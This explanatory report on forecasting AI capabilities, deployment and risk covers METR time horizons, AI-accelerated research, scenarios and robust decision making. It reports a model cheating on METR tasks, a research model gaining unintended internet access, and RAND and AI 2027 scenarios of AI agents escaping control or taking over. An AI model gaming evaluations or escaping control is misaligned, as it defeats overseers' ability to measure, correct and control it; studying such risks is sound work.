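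The largest possible break in these trends would come from AI speeding up AI research. METR investigated this at Anthropic with access to confidential evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part, summarises the findings in a blog post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She reports that Anthropic's AI capabilities improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, measured by an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. AI automation was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued.

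Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range around this estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and starts the comparison period in March 2024. Outsiders can't narrow the range. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

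Cotra works out how much faster researchers must be working to double the overall pace:

1. Capabilities grow through more computing power and through better algorithms. If computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour has to increase 4 to 9 times.
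3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that it is now about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally put the gain at about 12 times. This agrees with Cotra's figure, but hers depends on a simple model, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR experiment that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

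Sarma and colleagues set out three views of what happens as AI takes over more research, including a gradual one and a rapid one. On the gradual view, AI speeds up research slightly, then moderately, then dramatically, with visible effects at each stage. A forecaster can keep extending the trend, but has to let the pace rise and update often. On the rapid view, AI that improves AI creates a feedback loop that squeezes years of progress into months or weeks, perhaps inside a company before outsiders notice. Extending any past trend would then give a forecast far too low.

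On the bottleneck view, shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight limit progress no matter how much research AI does. A decade or more could pass between AI that fully automates research and superintelligence. Forecasts that extend the recent pace would then be too high.

The table shows how quickly the views diverge. It measures progress in years at the old pace, and every row starts at twice that pace. In the gradual row, the pace doubles every two years, and in the rapid row it doubles every six months. In the bottleneck row, it falls back to the old pace after six months. These rates are invented for illustration.

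| View | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 0.5 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| Rapid | 0.6 | 4.3 | 22 |
| Bottleneck | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The three views lead to almost the same answer after three months, and they differ by much less than METR's range of uncertainty. After two years, progress under the rapid view is almost nine times as great as under the bottleneck view. A forecaster can therefore ignore the dispute when giving probabilities for next quarter, but a plan for 2029 needs a scenario for each view.

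Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power for experiments counts against the strongest bottleneck claims, but a shortage could still come later, which he had always considered more plausible. Some improvements may also work only at a larger scale of training, which AI labour alone cannot supply.

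### Breaks in deployment

A capability can advance smoothly even when access to it stops suddenly. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, laid in 1858, failed after about a month and took eight years to replace.

The US government caused a similar break in 2026. The legal publication Lawfare described in October how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. The withdrawal didn't change what the models could do, so it wouldn't have affected a capability forecast, but a forecast of how many customers would use them that week, based on the previous month, would have been badly wrong.

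One forced withdrawal in the four years since ChatGPT's release is not enough to estimate a reliable rate. The correction for small classes from the second test gives 2/6, or 33% a year, but the true chance could be much lower if the government regards the June withdrawal as a mistake, or higher if it regards it as a precedent. A company can sometimes make a decision without a better estimate. If a backup supplier costs $50,000 a year, and three weeks without the company's main AI model would cost $1 million, the backup is worth paying for at any yearly chance above 5%.

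### Signs that breaks drive a question

Some signs suggest that a jump is coming and that a forecaster may be able to predict it:

- Progress on one quantity has no effect until another passes a threshold. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 was about as fast as the record-holding ocean liners of 1909, but no plane could compete with ships on the Atlantic until its range reached about 1,600 miles. When Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop crossing in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the record liner. Similarly, an AI may improve at every part of a job for years before it is reliable enough to work without supervision.
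- A newer method is behind the record but improving faster. Anyone who watched rocket speeds rise in the 1950s could have predicted that the first missile to cross the Atlantic would be far faster than any plane.

Other signs suggest that the forecaster should widen the range or make the forecast conditional:

- The past record has no consistent shape. All ten trends that looked sometimes linear and sometimes exponential contained jumps, compared with about half of the 20 with a steady shape.
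- The question concerns one feature of a product, such as its size, instead of its overall value. The 16 trends of this type that Grace counted averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7.
- The pace has recently changed, and nobody knows whether the change is permanent.

Scenarios should be the main method when one decision by a regulator or company would settle the answer and similar cases have been too rare to estimate how often they occur. They should also be the main method when informed people's estimates of the yearly chance of a sudden break differ so much that some would justify changing the plan and others would not.

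A technology's fame is a poor guide to whether it caused a sudden break. Penicillin transformed medicine, and syphilis was one of its main early uses. But AI Impacts found no sudden drop in US syphilis deaths equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate, because deaths were already falling quickly.

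## Sorting questions about AI capabilities, deployment and risk

The four tests can give conflicting results for the same question. The outcome of a treaty vote due next month will soon be known, but governments may react to a forecast of it, and there may be no earlier treaty to compare it with. A planner needs to know which test to apply first and which takes priority when they conflict.

### A procedure with four verdicts

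The procedure leads to one of four methods: a trend baseline; a judged probability forecast, in which people start from a base rate and adjust it; conditional forecasts, with a separate probability under each scenario; or scenarios alone, with any probability reported as an opinion.

1. Look for past cases. If informed people reject each other's lists, or their answers differ a hundredfold, use scenarios alone.
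2. Ask whether readers of the forecast would change the outcome. If their reaction could push the probability across the threshold for the decision, use conditional forecasts inside scenarios.
3. Ask how often sudden breaks occur. If there is a trend and breaks are rare, use the trend baseline. If breaks are common enough to count, use a judged forecast. If one break of unknown frequency would settle the answer, use conditional forecasts, with the break as the condition.
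4. Count the rounds of forecast, result and correction before the decision. With one or two, widen the range. With none, replace a baseline or judged forecast with conditional forecasts inside scenarios, unless people have beaten simple baselines at a similar horizon.

Past cases come first because the other steps depend on them. A quick answer helps mainly by adding to the list of past cases, so a long list can make up for a slow answer, as it did for the 1980 forecast of world population. The planner also needs past cases to estimate a probability for each response, because without them those probabilities are only guesses.

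Reactions come before breaks and timing because reactions distort the feedback. The doctor who spread typhoid while diagnosing it got many quick results, and each one reinforced his mistake. Breaks come before timing because good scores on a smooth trend show only that no break has happened yet.

This ordering is a proposal, and nobody has tested whether planners who follow it make better decisions. A test would need several hundred questions, sorted before anyone forecasts them, to show whether baselines beat forecasts made by judgement on the questions assigned to baselines. It should also check whether two planners working separately sort the questions the same way, since several steps rest on judgement.

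Forecasters who rely on judgment should still write down the baseline first and explain any departure from it. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts surveyed in late 2025 gave median forecasts for the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that it had solved five of the 15 problems, while earlier models had together solved three. Each problem is therefore worth almost seven points.

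### Ten questions and their verdicts

| Question | Status in early December 2026 | What decides the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's task time horizon at the end of 2027 | About one working week at 50% success | Steady growth, many models | Trend baseline |
| An AI proof settling P versus NP by the end of 2030 | Still open | Past cases, though people weight them differently | Judged forecast |
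| The year AI outperforms professionals in all non-physical work | Not reached | A possible break in the pace of AI research | Conditional forecasts |
| Share of US firms using AI at the end of 2027 | About 25% | Slow change, few breaks | Trend baseline |
| Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2027 | $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026 | Growth that changes quickly | Judged forecast |
| Next yearly estimate of the employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs | 19% | A short record | Judged forecast |
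| Another announced pause in frontier training by the end of 2027 | Two in 2026 | A few recent cases | Judged forecast |
| A US law requiring approval before release by the end of 2028 | Proposed | Reactions, and a possible incident | Conditional forecasts |
| An AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | None so far | No agreed past cases | Scenarios alone |
| A small group gaining lasting political control through AI | None so far | No agreed past cases | Scenarios alone |

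The question about the share of firms using AI is the easiest of the ten. Fortune reported in December 2026 that a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures, and that use at work is rising gradually. No single company's decision can change the share much. A change in the survey's wording could change it more, so the resolution criteria should specify the wording.

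### The task time horizon, worked through

The forecaster first has to decide what counts as a result. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the model cheated on some tasks. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, while at the latest pace the horizon would grow only about 12-fold by the end of 2027. The rule on cheating could therefore matter more than the progress in the forecast period. Here cheating counts as failure, and the result is the longest 50% horizon that METR publishes for tasks of the kind in its November 2026 update.

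The update by Kinniment and colleagues appeared on 20 November, about 13 months before the end of 2027. Faisal puts the current horizon at about 40 hours, or a working week. The forecaster can start from the trend because there are many past cases, AI companies want high scores whether or not anyone makes a forecast, and new models arrive every few months.

Testing the method on the previous year shows how far off it might be. In January 2026 the record was about five hours, and METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days. Extending that for ten months gives about 25 hours for November, more than a third below the actual figure. The older seven-month doubling time would have given only 13 hours. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 ranged from 15 hours at the 20th percentile to 40 hours at the 80th, and the horizon reached the top of that range a month early. The comparison is rough because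 METR changed its tasks, but the recent pace gave a closer estimate than the long-run one.

Measurement error adds to the uncertainty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports errors that are often a factor of two in either direction, mostly because of which tasks happen to be in the set. The curve fitting can also distort the result. Crediting Claude Opus 4.6 with success on every task under 15 minutes, which was better than its real performance, lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve fell more steeply without the failures on easy tasks. If the starting and final figures each have an independent error of a factor of two, the combined error is a factor of about 2.7 (2^√2).

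The table allows for that error. The weights are one forecaster's judgement, and the thresholds are a working month (160 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours).

| Pace until the end of 2027 | Weight | Expected horizon | Chance of at least 160 hours | Chance of at least 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further growth | 5% | 40 hours | 0% | 0% |
| Doubling every 7 months | 25% | 145 hours | 42% | 0% |
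| Doubling every 3.6 months | 55% | 490 hours | 99% | 0% |
| Doubling every 2.5 months | 15% | 1,470 hours | 100% | 27% |
| Weighted result | 100% | | 80% | 4% |

Overall, the median is about 410 hours, or ten working weeks, and the 80% range runs from about 100 to 1,300 hours.

The 80% chance of reaching a working month hardly depends on the weights. Doubling the weight on the fastest pace, at the expense of the 3.6-month pace, leaves it at 80%. The same change raises the chance of reaching a working year from 4% to 8%. If the fastest pace means doubling every two months, which nobody has yet observed over a whole year, the chance of reaching a working year rises to 13% even with the original weights. The trend can therefore support a probability for the working month, but the working year needs a conditional forecast for each view of how much AI will speed up AI research.

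Sarma and colleagues suggest that once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, planners should revisit plans that assume AGI is far away. An 80% chance of a month-long (160-hour) horizon is a good reason to prepare for that review now. But the horizon is the length of well-specified tasks that AI has a 50% chance of completing, so reaching 160 hours would not prove that AI can do real projects of that length.

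Forecasting the growth of AI time horizons is safer than forecasting their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Asking by what factor the horizon will grow on the same tasks avoids much of that problem.

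### Two harder questions about capabilities

P versus NP is the problem of whether every question whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Quanta Magazine reported on 3 December 2026 that the problem was still open. Complexity theorists disagree about how close a proof is. Scott Aaronson wrote in November that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Lance Fortnow wrote in December that he did not expect to see one in his lifetime "by man or machine".

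Two ways of counting give very different starting points. Before AI began to contribute, mathematicians solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in about 160 problem-years (the number of open problems multiplied by the years they stayed open), or about 0.6% per problem per year. Over the four years to the end of 2030, that gives 2.5%. In 2026, AI helped settle one of the six problems still open. With the correction for small classes, that gives 2/8, or 25% a year, which compounds to 68% over four years. The second figure is probably too high, because the count starts in a year with a success and treats P versus NP as no harder than the Riemann hypothesis.

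The two answers differ by a factor of about 27, under the hundredfold limit, so a judged forecast between them is reasonable. Whether it is useful depends on the decision. A university planning its mathematics courses might act on a 20% chance and would need a better estimate. A bank worried about its encryption should not use this forecast at all, because it covers a proof either way. Only a proof that P = NP could threaten encryption, and then only if it led to a practical method. Aaronson and Fortnow both believe that P ≠ NP.

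When AI will outperform professionals in all non-physical work is a harder question, even though it has attracted more forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put a 25% chance on this happening by 2039 and 75% by 2065, assuming that a majority of the institute's panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it happens at all gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065.

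The word "all" makes the date depend on the occupation that AI learns last. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the weakest field is 1,000 times behind software, it needs ten more doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024) to reach software's current level, which would take three years at the latest pace and almost six at the older one.

The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work may be more than a hundredfold. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates on METR's scale with data that OpenAI and Google published on tasks from their own staff. He estimated that on 1 September the best AI had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 177 times Google's. Those multiples imply horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Some of this gap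 may be an artefact, because Naam estimated the METR figure from a different index and some of the real tasks may have been impossible, an objection he discusses.

AI models also appear to have improved at work that requires judgement, though the rating scale is coarse. According to Newsroom America, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Two ratings are too few to establish a trend. How quickly models improve at this work may depend on whether AI speeds up AI research, which has no known past frequency to base a probability on. A planner should therefore give one range of dates for a future in which research accelerates and another for one in which it meets a bottleneck.

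### Revenue and young workers' jobs

A revenue forecast depends on which trend the forecaster extends. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's report on the company's securities filing of 2 November. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. Revenue would reach $79 billion in the third quarter of 2027 if it kept growing 47% a quarter, but only $26 billion if the growth rate halved every quarter.

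Both paths extrapolate from past data, so the forecaster has to judge what is slowing growth, such as customers reaching their budget limits or Anthropic running short of computing power. The forecaster can use quarterly results to correct the forecast three times before the final answer. The question also has to name the company, because if it covers whichever AI company is largest, a rival could overtake Anthropic and change the answer without any change in Anthropic's business.

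Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) estimated in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Another team could get a different number from the same labour market by classifying different jobs as most exposed or choosing a different comparison group, so the resolution criteria should use Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's next estimate with the same method. A judged forecast for next year is reasonable, but the range should be wide because the record is only a few years long.

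A ministry deciding whether to subsidise young workers may prefer a forecast of something it can count directly, such as the share of new hires at the top 15 technology companies who have at most one year of experience. That share is about 7%, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects it to stay close to 7% through 2040. The forecast is a sensible no-change baseline for 2027, but the 2040 figure gives little information about what would happen if AI could do most junior work, so the ministry should ask about that case separately.

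### Pauses, laws and catastrophes

OpenAI has announced two pauses. On 18 August 2026, Axios reported a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

If pauses arrive at a constant rate r, the chance of at least one in a period t is 1 − e^(−rt). If these are the only two since ChatGPT came out four years ago, the rate is one every 24 months, and the chance of another by the end of 2027 is about 42%. If the count starts after the August announcement, there has been one pause in about 3.6 months, and the chance is about 97%. Both pauses came from one company within two months, so the 97% figure may mostly reflect a short run of trouble there.

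OpenAI has since removed live internet access from frontier training, which makes a repeat of the September incident less likely. It has also built a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This could make short pauses more common, but also too routine to announce. A forecaster might reasonably estimate 70%. The resolution criteria should state how long a pause must last and whether it must cover all of a company's frontier training, since the August pause covered only part of it.

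No US law requires approval before the release of an AI model. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported on 4 December that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require such approval, and that none of the three main proposals in Congress had become law. Forecasters can use the long record of past bills to count how many became law, but few of those bills dealt with a subject that could change so much after one event. Until January 2029, a bill also needs President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

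Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious AI incident before the end of 2028, and the law has a 30% chance of passing if there is an incident and a 5% chance if there isn't. The law's overall chance is then 12.5% (0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 5%), which is too low if there is an incident and too high if there isn't. A company that should hire staff to handle approvals once the chance passes 20% would wait if it had only the overall number. With the two conditional numbers, it would still wait, but it would know to start hiring soon after an incident. Publishing the forecasts may change how hard companies and campaigners lobby, which is another reason to state what each number assumes.

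In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' and experts' median probabilities of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 were less than sixfold apart. But individual estimates varied far more, and forecasters rejected the past cases that others used for comparison. No one will be able to check these forecasts against outcomes before the important decisions are made. Scenarios should therefore guide the plan, while forecasters put probabilities on smaller events that would come earlier, such as a finding that an AI system can evade shutdown.

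Estimates of the chance that a small group gains lasting political control through AI have even less support. Historians can list many coups, but those coups needed enough soldiers and officials to cooperate. The main worry about AI is that it could replace those people, so past coups lack the feature that makes the question important. If "lasting" means twenty years, nobody could confirm until 2050 that a 2030 takeover had lasted. A published probability could prompt governments to add safeguards or encourage a group to move first, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

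### When the date or the wording changes the verdict

A small change to a question can change which method suits it. For the task time horizon, a threshold of one working month led to a different choice than a threshold of one working year.

| Original question | Changed question | Change in verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Task time horizon at the end of 2027 | Task time horizon at the end of 2032 | Trend baseline to conditional forecasts |
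| AI outperforms professionals in all non-physical work | AI passes a named accounting exam by the end of 2027 | Conditional forecasts to judged forecast |
| One company announces a pause | All leading AI companies pause together | Judged forecast to scenarios alone |
| A law requires approval before release by the end of 2028 | A committee approves the MONITOR Act by the end of 2027 | Conditional forecasts to judged forecast |
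| A small group gains lasting control through AI | Soldiers attempt a coup in a named country in 2027 | Scenarios alone to judged forecast |

The date matters for the time-horizon question. If the date were moved to the end of 2032, doubling every seven months would give tasks that take a person about 28 working years, and doubling every 3.6 months would give tasks that take about 25,000 working years. METR could not time people on tasks this long, so the measure would become unusable long before the deadline.

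The required success rate can change a forecast without changing whether the question suits a forecast or scenarios. METR models the chance that an AI completes a task that takes people t hours as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. With that β, the median forecast of a 410-hour 50% horizon at the end of 2027 implies an 80% horizon of about 41 hours. A planner who needs 80% reliability but uses the 50% figure would overestimate the length of tasks AI can handle by a factor of ten.

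### Two errors

One error is to answer a question with a more precise number than it can support. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel rated AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

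This is useful evidence that experts now expect more from AI. But the levels have no unit, and nobody can measure a technology's place on the scale to two decimal places. The average also hides movement in both directions. Among participants who answered twice, 15% raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Using 8.06 to set a budget would mean treating a change in opinion as a measurement of the future.

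A common sign of this error is that people agree on a number but picture different outcomes. One expert might use level 8 for an economy that grows a little faster, and another for an economy with few office jobs. A planner can check for the error by asking what would change if the number were twice as high or half as high. If nobody can answer, the number is not guiding the decision.

The opposite error is to write scenarios when a count would be enough. Suppose a software company writes four scenarios about how many US firms will use AI next year, and its managers spend a day debating which is most plausible. The Census Bureau already counts those firms, and their share changes slowly. The share is probably almost the same in all four scenarios, so the debate cannot affect the company's plan for the year.

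One sign of this error is that the scenarios have not yet diverged by the date of the decision. Another is that the company budgets for the most vivid scenario although nobody has looked up the base rate. The company can correct this by first working out the baseline and its range, then checking whether any scenario would fall outside that range before the decision. If none would, it can plan from the baseline and keep the scenarios for later years.

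People can also keep relying on a scenario after data become available. Naam compares the task lengths in the original *AI 2027* scenario with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the scenario's task lengths are 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the scenario describes benchmark tasks and the companies' data describe messier work. But a company deciding next year how much of its own work to give to AI should start from results on its own tasks, which it can collect within weeks.

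## Building scenarios and choosing plans that hold up across them

Four of the ten questions sorted above call for scenarios, either alone or with a probability under each one. Methods for building a set of scenarios differ mainly in how many uncertainties they can handle and how planners decide which futures to leave out.

### Crossing two uncertain drivers

Pierre Wack, the planner behind Shell's oil scenarios, began by separating outcomes that past events had already determined from those still uncertain. In a 1985 *Harvard Business Review* article, he compared this to predicting floods on the Ganges. Once heavy monsoon rain falls in the upper basin, floods are certain to reach the towns downstream within days. His team at Shell noticed that some oil-exporting states already earned more than they could usefully spend, which gave those states a reason to leave oil in the ground.

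Suppose the labour ministry wants scenarios for software developers in 2031. Most of the students who will graduate by 2029 have already enrolled, so every scenario can assume the same supply of new developers until then. The ministry then lists what is still uncertain and picks two drivers, the factors that distinguish one scenario from another. These should be the factors that would change its plans most and that it can predict least, in this case the pace of AI research and how quickly companies reorganise their work around AI.

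| | Companies reorganise slowly | Companies reorganise quickly |
|---|---|---|
| AI research meets a bottleneck | Developers use AI as a tool, and most keep their jobs | Companies cut too many staff and later rehire some |
| AI research accelerates | Jobs hold steady for years, then fall together once a few firms show how to manage without developers | Most of the losses come within two years |

The ministry might not have thought of the future in which AI is very capable but companies are slow to use it. In that future, employment figures would look reassuring until just before employment fell.

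The two drivers have to be able to vary independently. If faster research almost always made companies reorganise faster, two of the four futures would hardly ever happen, and the grid would in effect have one driver.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, places its five AI scenarios from July 2025 on a similar grid. One axis is the speed of AI progress, and the other is how far a few developers dominate the most advanced systems.

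Some planners build scenarios by varying a single driver. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI governance, gives two examples. The economist Anton Korinek compared futures in which AGI arrives in about 5 years, in about 20 years, or not in the foreseeable future. Anthropic compared futures in which making AI safe is easy, moderately hard or nearly impossible. Combining the two sets gives nine scenarios and can change the advice, because someone who wants AGI to arrive late if safety is hard may want it sooner if safety is easy.

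A grid this small leaves out everything except its drivers. Wack thought scenarios that only combined obvious uncertainties gave managers little help, and he spent most of his effort on the forces behind those uncertainties.

### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis handles more drivers. The planner lists the parameters that matter and the values each could take, generates every combination of values, and deletes the combinations whose values cannot occur together.

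The number of combinations grows quickly as parameters are added. In one study that Convergence Analysis reviews, Hua and Belfield asked how well EU competition law would work in different AI futures. Their parameters gave 486 combinations, too many to examine one by one, so they mostly looked at each parameter separately and missed any effects of combining them. Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters and 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts about each parameter and used a computer to find four scenarios that best represented clusters of the answers. The quality of these scenarios is limited by the quality of the experts' forecasts.

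The Centre for Future Generations describes how it built its set between August 2024 and April 2025:

1. Its staff listed 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI.
2. They kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether a binding international safety agreement exists.
3. They treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations.
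4. They deleted combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, working with pairs and triplets of answers.
5. They grouped the rest into ten storylines, drafted them year by year, and revised them with comments from 20 experts.

The five published scenarios run from a plateau in AI progress to a rapid take-off, and some have more than one ending. The Centre considered giving each a likelihood but decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to take every possibility seriously.

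It explains four of its deletions, which alone reduce the 512 combinations to 210. One removes futures in which the US and China race for strategic dominance even though AI cannot yet speed up research. That deletion depends on a judgement about what would alarm governments, which someone could reasonably dispute.

Two other deletions would mislead some readers. The Centre removed futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, exist without large-scale misuse. It considered these futures less relevant to policy, not unlikely. A government that used this set to test a ban on such models would not test it against a future in which people use them widely without serious harm.

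Another rule excludes futures without an international agreement in which one developer is a year ahead of all its rivals while the US lead over China is under a year. The Centre counts the US being behind as a lead under a year, so the rule, read literally, also excludes every future without an agreement in which a Chinese developer is more than a year ahead.

The Centre dropped job losses from its parameters because they depend on how capable AI becomes. But the labour ministry's choice between plans depends on job losses, so it should add them to the Centre's scenarios or build its own set.

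### One future in detail

*AI 2027* was written one period at a time, without a grid or list of parameters to start from. The first draft began with the period up to mid-2025 and continued until it reached an ending, then was scrapped and the process repeated. According to its own account, the scenario was not written toward a particular ending. After the first ending, in which AI takes over, a more hopeful branch was written from roughly the same starting point. About 25 role-play exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the text.

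The AI Futures Project intended its scenario, AI 2027, as a best guess about the future, so unlike most scenarios it is also a prediction. The group also wanted to start a debate, so it offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

Writing a scenario month by month forces authors to explain how one event leads to the next. With a grid, a planner can write "AI research accelerates" without saying who has the computing power or what rival governments do about it. The detail also let the authors check their scenario against events, and they later found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace it described.

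A single scenario cannot show whether a plan would hold up in different futures. A government that prepared only for *AI 2027* would not learn how its preparations would fare if progress stalled. The scenario's second ending does not help much, because both endings assume the same rapid progress until they diverge. *AI 2027* is also not anywhere near a robust prediction after April 2027, in its authors' own view.

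One role-play exercise takes four hours and 8 to 14 people. It starts when a US company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. Most runs end with superintelligence, and a few include a world war. Because every run begins with a superhuman coder, the results are little evidence of how likely superintelligence is. They are more useful for showing how governments might act once they believe superintelligence is close.

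### Acting out a crisis

RAND runs shorter exercises called "Day After AGI", in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours responding to a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead. They usually play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and are still spreading.

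The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to deter it from moving against Taiwan. If an AI had acted alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. The government could hardly do both, so the players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have taken over. RAND calls these no-regret options.

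In another scenario, China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year, and an American company says it already has AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) write in another *Infinite Potential* report that the players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Disagreements about what AGI means are much easier to settle before a crisis.

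Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in its first year or so, and the RAND centre responsible for it now reports hundreds of simulations. Running a scenario many times does not make the crisis more likely. Smith and colleagues chose a loss of control over AI because its effects could be very large, although they did not know how it might happen. The players are also not always the people who would make the decisions in a real crisis. One of the four runs had 12 players, only one of whom was a current or former government official.

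The results of repeated games can also reflect the games' rules. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* run over four years, and concludes that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial to preventing catastrophe. Both conclusions may be true, but a game with a race built into it will tend to produce the problems of a race. The most reliable findings from such exercises are the gaps they expose, such as a missing plan or a question that no participant can answer.

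### Robust decision making

No-regret options are rare, because most preparations cost something in futures where nobody needs them. Robust decision making is a method for comparing such plans. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, developed it at RAND for decisions whose effects last decades. Ordinary decision analysis puts a probability on each future and then finds the best plan. Robust decision making starts from a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails:

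1. List the possible plans, the uncertain factors and a measure of success, and build a model that connects them.
2. Use a computer to run each plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertain factors.
3. Find the conditions under which the most promising plan does badly.
4. Change the plan, often by adding a step to take only if a warning sign appears, and run it again.

A planner can compare plans by regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1951. The regret of a plan in a given future is how much worse it does than the best available plan. If L(p, f) is the loss from plan p in future f, the regret is L(p, f) minus the lowest loss that any plan has in f. A cautious planner chooses the plan whose largest regret across the futures is smallest.

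Take the region with 100,000 developers and the bottleneck, gradual and rapid views of AI research. Suppose that they lead to 0, 12,000 and 60,000 lost jobs. Each developer who loses a job and has no training place costs the region $40,000. The ministry is considering three plans:

- It could wait and fund nothing in advance.
- It could pay now for 60,000 training places at $10,000 each.
- It could choose a flexible plan, paying for 12,000 places now and giving colleges $2,000 for each of 48,000 more that they keep available. It would pay another $12,000 for each of these if it needed them.

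The table gives the cost of each plan in millions of dollars, with the regret in parentheses.

| Plan | Bottleneck: no jobs lost | Gradual: 12,000 lost | Rapid: 60,000 lost | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 480 (264) | 2,400 (1,800) | 1,800 |
| Pay for all places now | 600 (600) | 600 (384) | 600 (0) | 600 |
| Flexible plan | 216 (216) | 216 (0) | 792 (192) | 216 |

The flexible plan is the cheapest in only one of the three futures, but in the other two it costs at most $216 million more than the cheapest plan.

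The ministry can also work out which probabilities would change its choice of plan. Suppose it gives the gradual future a 20% chance. Waiting is cheaper on average only if the chance of the rapid future is below about 7%, and paying for every place now is cheaper only if it is above 67%. A forecaster who gives the rapid future a 10% chance and one who gives it 60% would therefore recommend the same plan.

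In step 3, the ministry might find that colleges cannot open 48,000 places in time. In the rapid future, the flexible plan would then leave 48,000 people without training and cost $2,136 million, raising its worst regret from $216 million to $1,536 million. The ministry should check the colleges' capacity before doing more work to estimate the probability of the rapid future.

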